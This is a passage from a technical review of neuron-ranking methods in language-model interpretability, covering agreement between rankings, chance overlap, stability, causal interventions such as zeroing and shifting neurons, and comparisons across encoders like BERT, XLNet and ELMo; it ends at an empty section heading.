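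In the opposite pattern, the linear probe with random or reversed neurons beat the Gaussian probe with its own top neurons. The Gaussian probe's accuracy stopped rising early and sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label. Few or none of the informative neurons had Gaussian-distributed activations, so the probe modelled them badly. In both patterns, comparing one probe's reversed ranking with the other's original ranking would put the wrong ranking first.

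Comparing rankings with the same probe gives more sensible results. In most settings, each probe did best with neurons taken in a ranking's original order, worse with random neurons and worst with the reversed order, so all three methods find informative neurons to some extent. The linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when the sets of neurons were small, but its own ranking did better as the sets grew. The mean-difference ranking usually did somewhat worse than both.

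The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear one with six of the seven rankings at 10 neurons, and with five of the seven at both 50 and 150. These results come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another across paired results.

Comparing rankings with a single probe is not entirely fair. When Fan and colleagues tested rankings with a linear probe, those from other linear probes scored best, perhaps because they select neurons that linear probes can use. A ranking should therefore also be tested with a probe unrelated to the method that produced it, and the result is more convincing if both probes agree.

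### Agreement between methods

Fan and colleagues count a ranking method's selection of a neuron as a vote for it, instead of using probe accuracy. They assume that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. They compared six methods: mean differences, intersection over union, the Gaussian ranking, and linear weight ranking with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both. They applied these to BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual model XLM-R, with labels for parts of speech, semantic tags and syntactic chunks.

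Their scores measure the overlap of two sets by the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

o(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The first score, AvgOverlap, is a method's average overlap with the other methods. If S_m is the set of top neurons of method m and there are M methods, then

AvgOverlap(m) = Σ o(S_m, S_j) / (M − 1), over all other methods j

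This ignores the order within each set. NeuronVote takes it into account by giving each neuron points for its position in the other methods' rankings. With s top neurons, the first gets s points, the second s − 1, and so on. The neurons with the most points form a consensus set S_best, and

NeuronVote(m) = o(S_m, S_best)

Suppose method A's top three neurons are 1, 2 and 3, method B's are 1, 3 and 4, and method C's are 2, 1 and 5. A shares two of four distinct neurons with B and two of four with C, so its AvgOverlap is 0.5. For A's NeuronVote, B and C together give 5 points to neuron 1, 3 points to neuron 2, 2 points to neuron 3, and 1 point each to neurons 4 and 5. The consensus set is therefore 1, 2 and 3, the same neurons A selected, so A's NeuronVote is 1.0. A method can match the consensus even though it agrees only moderately with each of the other methods.

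The table shows the scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12:

| Ranking | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear weight, both penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Linear weight, L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Linear weight, L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
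| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues' main finding, that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, describes the pairs that overlap most. Mean differences and linear weight ranking with both L1 and L2 penalties shared 66%, and linear weight ranking with both penalties shared up to 64% with the L1-only version. The L2 ranking shared at most 29% with any other method, and mean differences shared at most 30% with intersection over union. No method had an average overlap above 0.27.

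Agreement also depends on the layer. From layer 6 to layer 12 of BERT, the NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 to 0.391 for linear weight ranking with both penalties, but only from 0.550 to 0.515 for mean-difference ranking. Fan and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the last layer are highly correlated, which makes it harder to select among them.

They also warn that methods can agree and still share an error. If most voters form a "lobby" with nearly identical rankings, a better method that selects different neurons gets a low score. Three of their six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties, which could give such probes too much influence. But a lobby of probes can't explain every high score, because mean-difference ranking uses no probe and still scored highest.

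Voting and retraining can give conflicting results. The Gaussian ranking came last in the vote on small sets, but in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the linear probe did better with small sets from this ranking than with its own top neurons. This is likely because greedy selection skips neurons that duplicate earlier ones, while mean-difference ranking includes them. Skipping duplicates helps a new probe but reduces the overlap with methods that keep them. A low vote is therefore a reason to examine a ranking further, but not enough to reject it.

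### Overlap by chance

Two rankings share some top neurons even if both are random. Suppose each selects 100 of 768 neurons. A neuron in the first set has a probability of 100/768, or 0.13, of also being in the second, so the expected overlap is

100 × 100/768 = 13.0 neurons

For three random sets, each neuron in the first must be in both of the others, which gives

100 × (100/768)² = 1.7 neurons

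Antverg and Belinkov reach the same numbers by counting all possible selections. In all 156 settings, their three rankings shared more of their top 100 neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. Chance overlap depends strongly on the size of the sets. Two random sets of 10 neurons share 0.13 on average, and two sets of 50 share 3.3. In BERT's joint vector of 9,984 neurons, two random sets of 100 share only one on average.

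Fan and colleagues' pairwise percentages are probably Jaccard indices, although the paper defines them as an intersection, which could mean the plain share of neurons in common. Averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons, the same calculation gives a chance overlap of 2% for a Jaccard index and 4% for the plain share, and random sets in the paper's comparison overlapped by less than 3%. For two sets of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.66 means that they share about 80% of their neurons, and 0.27 means about 43%.

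An overlap above the average for random sets can still be luck. The probability that two random sets of k neurons out of N share exactly x is

P(x) = C(k, x) · C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. For two top-50 sets from 768 neurons, the probability of sharing at least six is 9.8%, and the probability of sharing at least seven is 3.7%. Seven shared neurons are therefore significant at the usual 5% level, if the researcher makes only one comparison.

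Studies often make hundreds of comparisons. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues compare the top 50 neurons for grammatical number in 666 pairs of languages. If all the sets were random, about 24 pairs would share seven or more neurons. The researchers use a permutation test, which simulates random selections, to estimate the probability of getting each overlap or a larger one by chance. They then apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/666, the next with 0.05/665, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. By the formula above, the pair with the largest overlap would need to share at least 12 neurons to pass.

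An overlap can also be statistically significant but very small. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B that predict whether it answers factual questions correctly. From 348,160 neurons, they selected ten using one set of questions and four using another, and the two selections shared one neuron. Two random selections of these sizes would share a neuron with a probability of about 10 × 4/348,160, or 0.0001, but of the 13 neurons they found, 12 were in only one selection.

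Random sets are also a weak baseline. If activations are not standardised, outlier dimensions can rank high by mean difference for almost any property, so two such rankings may overlap even if they share no linguistic information. Ranking the neurons for randomly shuffled labels would give a stricter baseline, because it shows how much overlap the method produces when there is no linguistic information to find.

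### Stability

A ranking should also stay much the same when the researcher repeats the procedure with another random seed or another sample of words. Mean-difference ranking and greedy selection with a Gaussian probe do not depend on the seed. Linear and latent-variable probes usually start from random weights and see the data in random order, so their rankings can vary with it. A logistic probe with an L2 penalty has a single best set of weights, so if its ranking changes with the seed, training probably stopped before reaching them.

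Recent measurements of stability mostly concern properties other than grammar. *NeST* (2026) uses logistic regression to select neurons related to harmful requests. When only the training seed changed, the selections had an average Jaccard index of 0.77, ranging from 0.63 to 0.91 across models. Changing the dataset of harmful requests had less effect, and the index stayed above 0.9 for most models. Researchers who train a probe only once could therefore mistake the effect of the seed for a difference between datasets.

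Blicharz and Grunwald varied both the seed and the data. They divided their texts into five parts, trained on four of them at a time, and repeated this with three seeds, which gave 15 selections of neurons for each text generator. The average Jaccard index between selections was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with the 0.003 to 0.005 expected by chance. Between 45 and 62 neurons appeared in at least 80% of the selections.

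These results probably overstate how stable selections would be elsewhere. With the same division into five parts, any two training sets share three quarters of their texts. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the L1 penalty strength and amount of data that made the selections most stable, while requiring at least 50 neurons per selection.

Cavus and colleagues found less stability in Gemma 3 4B. They drew five bootstrap samples by sampling the original dataset with replacement, and used an L1 penalty to select neurons on each one. The average Jaccard index was 0.47 for trivia questions, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for questions from web searches. Each selection contained only about four to ten neurons, so changing one neuron has a large effect on the index. For example, two sets of four neurons that share three have an index of 0.6.

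Correlated neurons are a likely cause. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron outside the selection. As with duplicates, a small change in the data can make an L1 penalty keep a different neuron from a correlated group. When Cavus and colleagues instead used an L2 penalty and took the same number of neurons with the largest weights, at most 25% of these were also in the L1 selection, and none were for the web questions.

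They propose a checklist for claims that a few neurons encode something:

- Look for highly correlated neurons outside the selection. More than about 30% of selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 is a warning sign.
- Repeat the selection on at least five bootstrap samples. The average Jaccard index should be at least 0.7.
- Compare the L1 and L2 rankings, which should share at least half of their top neurons.
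- Change the neurons' activations in the network and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
- Repeat the selection on other datasets and models and measure the overlap.

Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical guidelines. The stability threshold of 0.7 is hard to apply to very small selections. Neurons that carry the same signal will fail the first test even if the ranking identifies that signal correctly.

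A ranking also depends on the amount of data used. *RACE* (2026) selects neurons in the language model Qwen3-4B that respond consistently to programming problems, and compares selections from smaller samples with the one from all 378 problems. For the top 1% of feed-forward neurons, the Jaccard index was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300. The smaller samples are part of the full one, so the index has to approach 1 as they grow, and selections from two separate samples of 300 problems would probably agree less. A linguistic study can run a similar test by comparing rankings from separate samples with equal numbers of words, and repeating the comparison with larger samples.

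The way a study measures activations can change the ranking far more than the seed does. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) selected neurons that help detect false medical answers in four language models, once from the raw activations and once from a score based on them. Detection worked similarly well with both, but the top-100 sets had Jaccard indices of only 0.03 to 0.05, so they shared between five and ten neurons. Standardising activations is a similar choice, so studies that rank neurons for linguistic properties should also check the ranking with and without it.

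Stability can't reveal an error that the method makes every time. If an L1 penalty drops the same near-duplicate neuron in every sample, the ranking looks stable but leaves out an informative neuron.

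## Testing whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons

A ranking can agree with other methods, stay stable across samples and pick out neurons that predict tense accurately, even if the encoder never uses those neurons. These checks concern encoded information, which a probe can read from the activations. Information is used if altering it changes the network's output. To test this, researchers alter the top neurons in one layer, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes in the probed property and in nothing else.

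### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose a neuron in layer 7 has the value 1 for past verbs and −1 for present ones, but every later weight that multiplies it is zero. A probe on layer 7 predicts tense perfectly from this neuron, but changing the neuron's value has no effect on the model's output.

A probe may be able to read a property only because the property correlates with something else the network needs, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) warns of such spurious encoding. The network may also have finished using the information in an earlier layer, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) suggests. That study removed the information about a property from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing phrase boundaries did not make the predictions worse, although a probe could read them from the activations. Across properties,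 probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the loss in prediction performance. The p-value of 0.871 implies that there were only about six properties, so the test could have missed even a fairly strong correlation.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the small language model Pythia-70m with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a short list of features, each usually spread over many neurons. Only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb. Removing the plural features from "men" in "the men in the park" made the model continue with a singular verb, but removing the corresponding singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. A test that altered only singular nouns would therefore underestimate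 how much the model uses number.

Models can also encode much more information than they use in tasks that don't involve grammar. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance.

### Correct lemma, wrong value

Antverg and Belinkov tested neuron rankings on multilingual BERT in three steps:

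1. Run the model up to layer 2, 7 or 12. This part of the model, E, turns a word w into a vector h = E(w).
2. Alter the top k neurons for every word in the sentence that has the property. This gives a new vector h′.
3. Run the rest of the model, D, and compare its prediction D(h′) with the original word.

If D(h′) differs from D(h), the later layers use the altered neurons. The model receives all the input words, so the correct output for each word is that word. The test therefore finds neurons that the model uses to reproduce a word's form, which may not be the ones it uses to make a verb agree with its subject.

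The error rate is the share of predictions that differ from the original word. Changes of tense and general damage both raise it, so Antverg and Belinkov also count how often the model outputs the correct lemma with the wrong value of the attribute, such as tense. If they alter tense neurons and "makes" becomes "made", the change counts. "Make" doesn't count because the tense is the same, and "prepared" doesn't because it is a different verb. With an ideal intervention, every error would have the correct lemma and the wrong value.

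The outputs have no human labels, so the language-processing library spaCy determines their lemmas and grammatical values. This limits the experiment to English, Spanish and French, and any mistakes by spaCy affect the measure.

### Zeroing and shifting

Antverg and Belinkov first set the top-ranked neurons to zero. In most settings, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors did appear, few were of the intended kind. The model mostly produced common words such as "and" and "if", and mostly meaningless punctuation after they zeroed 600 to 700 neurons. The three rankings gave similar results, and in some settings zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing from the top.

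They then shifted the activations towards the average for another label. To change a word from label z to label z′, they replaced the activation h_i of each of the top k neurons with

h_i + α_i (q(z′)_i − q(z)_i)

Here q(z)_i is the average activation of neuron i over training words with label z. The step α_i falls on a logarithmic scale from β for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 on development data. Higher values produced more of the intended changes but also more unrelated errors, so they chose 8 as a compromise.

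Suppose the top neuron averages −0.2 for present verbs and 0.3 for past verbs. A step of 1 moves the neuron's value for an average present verb from −0.2 to 0.3, the past average. A step of 8 moves it by 4.0, to 3.8, which is far above the past average and may be outside the neuron's normal range.

Shifting was much more effective than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons ranked highest by mean difference gave an error rate of 49%, and 37% of all predictions showed the intended change, with the correct lemma but the wrong gender. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1% and none of the intended changes. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted neurons in random order, the error rate sometimes rose a little. Shifting them in reverse rank order had no effect.

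### Comparing the three rankings

As more neurons shift, the share of intended changes rises and then levels off, while unrelated errors keep increasing. Antverg and Belinkov therefore compare the rankings at the saturation point, where adding neurons raises the share by less than 5% (of its current value) twice in a row. The table shows the share of predictions with the correct lemma and wrong value at that point, followed by the number of neurons shifted:

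| Property | Layer | Linear weight | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
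| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Mean-difference ranking has the highest share in five of the nine rows and never needs more neurons than the others. Linear weight ranking does slightly better for English tense, but with about twice as many neurons. The Gaussian ranking is never best, although it did well with small sets in the probing experiments.

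In the 24 settings that Antverg and Belinkov tested on multilingual BERT, mean-difference ranking had the highest share in 19 and linear weight ranking in the other five. Mean-difference ranking led less often in other models. In XLM-R, it led in 11 settings and linear weight ranking in eight, with five ties. In separate models for English, Spanish and French, it led in 13 of 24. For some properties, the share was low under every ranking. For English number in multilingual BERT, it never exceeded 17%.

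Mean-difference ranking does best here, although it usually did worse than the other two rankings in probing. A likely reason is that it keeps neurons with duplicate information near the top, while a greedy search skips them. If ten neurons carry the same gender signal and the later layers add them up, shifting only one leaves the other nine unchanged, and the model still produces the old gender.

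Antverg and Belinkov add that the Gaussian probe's ability to memorise words is no help here, because the intervention uses only the ranking.

Mean-difference ranking also produced a significantly higher error rate than the other two. Many of its top neurons evidently also serve other purposes, so altering them changes more than the chosen property.

### Does the shift favour mean-difference ranking?

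One objection to this comparison is that the shift uses the same averages as mean-difference ranking. With two labels, a neuron's score in that ranking is |q(z′) − q(z)|, and the size of its shift is that score multiplied by α. For any number of neurons, no other ranking can produce a larger total shift in the activations.

For example, suppose three neurons have mean differences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the intervention moves each of the two top-ranked neurons by about 8 times its mean difference. Mean-difference ranking selects neurons 1 and 2, which move by a total of 8.0 + 7.2 = 15.2. A linear probe might instead give its largest weights to neurons 1 and 3, because neuron 3 removes noise from neuron 1. These move by a total of only 8.0 + 0.8 = 8.8. The first intervention could have a larger effect simply because it moves the neurons further.

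The same problem weakens the comparison with the reversed ranking. The neurons at the bottom of a mean-difference ranking have nearly equal averages for both labels, so shifting them hardly changes their values. The output would therefore stay the same even if the model relied heavily on those neurons.

The size of the shift can't fully explain the difference in results, because linear weight ranking still produced more of the intended changes than mean-difference ranking for English tense. But the experiment can't show how much of mean-difference ranking's overall advantage comes from selecting better neurons rather than from larger shifts.

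One way to find out would be to rescale the shifts so that all rankings move the activation vector by the same distance. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this kind of control. It shifts a model's activations from one language towards another and compares the effect with that of equally long shifts in random directions.

Another test would avoid averages. A researcher could run two matching sentences, one with "makes" and one with "made", and copy the top neurons' activations from the "made" sentence into the "makes" sentence. Every neuron would then have a value that the model produced. If mean-difference ranking still led in both tests, the objection would be much weaker.

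### Why zeroing can mislead

Zeroing can miss neurons that the model uses, because other neurons may hold copies of the same information, as the retraining experiments of Dalvi and colleagues suggested. In multilingual BERT, the rest of the sentence may also reveal a verb's tense even when the tense neurons are zeroed. Zeroing also barely changes a neuron whose activations are usually close to zero.

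Later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes this recovery in some of its experiments, where zeroing the neurons it had identified as syntactic lowered accuracy on BLiMP by at most about 3%.

Zeroing can also exaggerate a neuron's importance because, as with masking in a probe, the neuron may rarely take the value zero. For example, zeroing an outlier dimension may cause the model's output to degrade severely even if that neuron carries no information about tense. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is safer.

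Comparing the damage with that from random neurons helps too, although random neurons will rarely include an outlier. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out a fuller test for removing a property from the whole activation vector:

- A probe can read the property before the removal.
- The model predicts words less well after the removal.
- Removing the same amount of random information does less damage.
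- Adding the property back restores most of the model's performance.

The last condition is especially useful because removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. If restoring tense alone doesn't repair the model, the intervention probably damaged something else.

### Deletion in translation models

The earlier deletion experiments measured how much a network's performance on its whole task fell. Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons in translation networks and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. They deleted neurons in order of cross-model correlation, which is higher for neurons that recur in separately trained networks. Deleting the top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5.

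They also deleted neurons in order of importance for English parts of speech, as ranked by linear weights. This damaged the translations less than deleting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than deleting from the bottom. Neurons for semantic tags mattered slightly more to the translations than neurons for parts of speech.

The neurons that best predict parts of speech are of some use for translation, but translation depends more on other neurons. We can't tell from BLEU what the network uses the part-of-speech neurons for. Deleting one might lower the score because the translation then has a noun in place of a verb, or because the neuron also carried the identity of the word.

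Results from Bau and colleagues suggest that deleting neurons is also a blunt way to remove information. In an English–Spanish network with 500 neurons in the layer they studied, deleting the top 50 by correlation lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. When they instead removed just five directions that the network shared with other networks, each a weighted mixture of neurons, the score fell by 15 points. Much of the information the network relied on was evidently spread over many neurons.

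### Number units and control of tense

Some of the first causal evidence about individual neurons and grammar came from recurrent networks, which language models used before transformers. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) started with ablation rather than a probe. They zeroed a language model's 1,300 units one at a time and tested whether it still preferred the correct verb in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy".

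Two units stood out. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy for plural subjects followed by a singular noun from 92.0% to 48.0%, and removing unit 988 lowered accuracy for singular subjects followed by a plural noun from 87.2% to 54.2%. Each unit mattered for only one grammatical number, and neither was essential in simple sentences, where the verb directly follows its subject.

To explain this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the other units. The probe could read the subject's number at first, but once the second noun appeared, these units mostly encoded that noun's number instead. They were enough to get the verb's number right in "the boy greets", but not when the verb was further from its subject. How important a unit seems can therefore depend on the test sentences. On a mixed set of natural sentences, deleting the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while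 deleting the singular unit had no comparable effect.

Bau and colleagues had already tried to control a network's output by setting neurons to chosen values. They looked for the encoder neurons that best predicted the tense of the translated word and changed their activations before the network produced its translation. In the English–Spanish network, changing a single neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best result came with a drop of about 2 BLEU points. Changing five neurons altered number in at most 37% of cases and gender in at most 21%, and changing more did not help.

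Changing the neuron by increasing amounts shifted the verb in the Spanish translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" from "apoyó" (supported) to the imperfect "apoyaba" and then to the present "apoya". The English–Chinese network needed a much larger change, probably because Chinese verbs do not usually mark tense.

Their measure of success was looser than Antverg and Belinkov's because it counted any corresponding word with the desired label, even if its lemma was different. In one example, the feminine noun "partes" became the masculine "partidos". The stricter measure would not count this, because the noun changed along with the gender. The 21% for gender here and the 37% in multilingual BERT are therefore not comparable.

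### Recent tests in large language models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest causal tests so far, covering seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they used 500 sentence pairs to find the neurons whose absolute activations differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions, relative to their variation, which is similar to a standardised mean-difference ranking. They then zeroed the top 1% of neurons and tested the model on the other 500 pairs.

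Setting the top-ranked neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random neurons. Replacing activations with their averages also lowered accuracy more for the top neurons than for random ones, so the result does not depend on zero being an unnatural value. The average drop varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B to only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where the effects were also inconsistent.

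Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected neurons separately from two halves of the data and found that the selections overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. Phenomena with more stable selections did not show significantly larger drops in accuracy, so a stable ranking does not guarantee that the model depends on the top-ranked neurons.

Disabling neurons can change a model's output without making it ungrammatical. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the feed-forward units in a language model, changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but many sentences can continue correctly with either a noun or an adjective. BLiMP is a better test of grammar because only one sentence in each of its pairs is correct.

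In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons from the start by their effect on the output. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which need "are" and "is". Each neuron's score was the difference in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly it affects the model's preference between the two verbs. A neuron can therefore score high only if it responds to whether the noun is singular or plural and influences the verb.

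About 200 hidden units in the feed-forward blocks accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, counting a unit once for each word position where it matters. The preference remained almost intact when Arora and colleagues set all the other hidden units to their average activations, but it almost disappeared when they set only the selected units to their averages. The second result means that the remaining units did not hold enough usable copies of the information to replace the selected ones.

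The definition of a neuron made a large difference. With an older scoring method, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many dimensions of the feed-forward blocks' outputs as hidden units to explain the same behaviour. Most rankings in this literature use the dimensions of layer outputs, so they may make a property seem more dispersed than it would among hidden units.

Changing a single hidden unit can sometimes change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues multiplied one unit's activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The unit had the highest score in a group that seemed to make the model name a capital. Scoring neurons this way requires an output that depends on the property, such as the choice between "is"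 and "are". This is harder for a property like part of speech, which affects many different words at once.

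## Comparing top neurons across encoders

Neuron 412 in one encoder does not correspond to neuron 412 in another. Training starts from random weights, so two networks of the same design can represent tense in different neurons, and networks of different designs may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers therefore mostly compare summaries of the rankings: how many neurons suffice to predict a property, which layers these neurons come from, how many are needed to predict each label, and how many labels share a neuron. These summaries depend on the probe and the encoder's size as well as on how the encoder represents grammar. Fewer studies match individual neurons across encoders by comparing their activations on the same text.

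### Four early encoders

Durrani and colleagues compared four encoders from 2018 and 2019, which newer models have since replaced. ELMo is a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions, and Transformer-ELMo is its transformer equivalent. BERT learns by predicting masked words. XLNet has the same size as BERT but learns to predict words in varying orders. For each encoder, they ranked the neurons of all layers together and looked for the smallest set that came within 0.5 points of the full probe's accuracy:

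| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Syntactic chunks | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

All four encoders needed more neurons for the two syntactic tasks than for the two word-level ones. The number of labels can't fully explain this, because syntactic chunking has only 22 labels, while word-level semantic tagging has 73.

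The differences between encoders are harder to interpret. For parts of speech, all four need nearly the same number of neurons. ELMo needs the fewest, but they make up the largest share of its total, three times BERT's share, so it could be called either the most focal encoder or the most dispersed. Durrani and colleagues found no correlation between an encoder's size and the number of neurons it needed.

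Depth may explain much of the difference in shares. Suppose tense depends on 30 neurons, and each layer passes a copy of them to the next. A probe needs only one copy, so it uses 30 neurons however many layers there are. That is 1.0% of the neurons in ELMo's three layers but only 0.3% of those in BERT's thirteen. Dividing the count by the width of a single layer avoids this problem. For parts of speech, this gives 52% of a layer for BERT and XLNet, 42% for Transformer-ELMo and 36% for ELMo, so ELMo is again the most focal.

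The counts are also imprecise because the search moves in steps of 1%, which is about 100 neurons in BERT and 31 in ELMo. BERT's true minimum for parts of speech could be anywhere from 301 to 400, so it could be lower than ELMo's 368.

The tolerance matters even more. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of 2 points instead of 0.5, the number of neurons that Transformer-ELMo needed for supertags fell from 2,365 to 716, and all four encoders needed between 675 and 734. The other 1,649 neurons had improved Transformer-ELMo's score by only 1.6 points. BERT's smaller set of 698 neurons scored 91.73% on the test words, against 92.16% for its full probe. That loss of 0.43 points is within the stricter tolerance, so on those words fewer than half of the 1,500 neurons in the table would have been enough.

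Shares are harder still to compare in recent models, because studies count different things as neurons. The table shows what share 400 neurons would be of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024:

| What counts as a neuron | Total | Share of 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the 32 layer outputs | 131,072 | 0.31% |
| Feed-forward hidden units | 458,752 | 0.09% |
| A broader count | about 1.5 million | 0.03% |

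*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the count of hidden units, and *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) provides the broader count.

### Layer profiles

A ranking over all layers also shows how many top neurons each layer contributes. For parts of speech, Durrani and colleagues found most of the top neurons in the lower layers of XLNet and Transformer-ELMo, while every layer of BERT and ELMo contributed. For semantic tags, the first layer after the embeddings contributed most in every encoder except BERT, where the middle layers contributed more. For supertags, the top neurons were closer to the final layers. For every task, BERT's top neurons were more spread out across layers than those of the other encoders, and XLNet's embedding layer contributed almost none.

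Durrani and colleagues consider a single probe over all layers fairer than a separate probe for each layer, and say it gives a sharper result. In earlier work by others, separate probes on Transformer-ELMo predicted parts of speech best from layer 1, but almost as well from layers 2 and 3. The single probe clearly favoured layer 1.

But the single probe may be sharper only because its penalty selects among near-copies. Each transformer layer adds its output to what it received, so much of the information passes through unchanged. Suppose layers 1, 2 and 3 carry the same tense signal at strengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. As with near-duplicates in a single layer, an L1 penalty puts all the weight on the strongest copy. The profile would then place tense entirely in layer 3, although a probe on any of the three layers would do equally well. Separate probes show where the information is available,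 while a joint probe shows which copy needs the smallest weight, and this partly depends on the scale of each layer's activations.

Activation scale may also have affected a result from Wang and colleagues, who used a strong L1 penalty to select neurons for grammaticality in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. The neurons came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last. Activations often grow with depth, so an L1 penalty may favour the last layer even if earlier layers carry the same information.

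The distribution of selected neurons across layers can change with the selection method, even within one model family. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds neurons tied to particular languages mostly in the early and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds few such neurons in the early layers of Llama-3.1 and a pronounced peak in the later ones.

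Two methods can also select a similar number of neurons in a layer but mostly different ones. In layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE, an established method for finding language neurons, selected 90 neurons and a newer method selected 91, but only 34 were the same. In layer 0, they selected 43 and 22 neurons, with only one in common.

The layer with the best individual neurons can differ from the layer where neurons together predict a feature best. In networks that generate music, McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, found that single neurons tracked pitch and two measures of timbre most closely towards the late layers, but probes that combined neurons did best in the middle layers.

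### Exclusive and shared neurons

XLNet and BERT needed equally many neurons for parts of speech overall, but XLNet needed far fewer for each label. Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive, meaning that each one serves fewer labels. The average number of labels per neuron is the sum of the labels' separate neuron counts divided by the number of distinct neurons. Suppose 400 neurons cover ten labels in each of two encoders. If each label needs 40 neurons in the first encoder and 120 in the second, the average neuron serves one label in the first and three in the second.

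The automatic search chose the same penalty strengths for BERT and XLNet on this task, so different settings do not explain the result. But the same strength can have a different effect on encoders whose activations differ in scale, and XLNet's include extreme outliers. Repeating the comparison with standardised activations would show whether XLNet's neurons are still more exclusive.

The masking tests don't consistently support the related claim that BERT is the most distributed of the four encoders. For parts of speech, accuracy in BERT was 73 points higher when keeping the top 20% of neurons than when keeping the bottom 20%, while the gap in XLNet was only 48 points. For semantic tags, the gap was 25 points in BERT and 65 in XLNet. BERT therefore looks more concentrated than XLNet for parts of speech but less concentrated for semantic tags, although the penalty strengths were the same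 in all four cases.

### fastText and multilingual BERT

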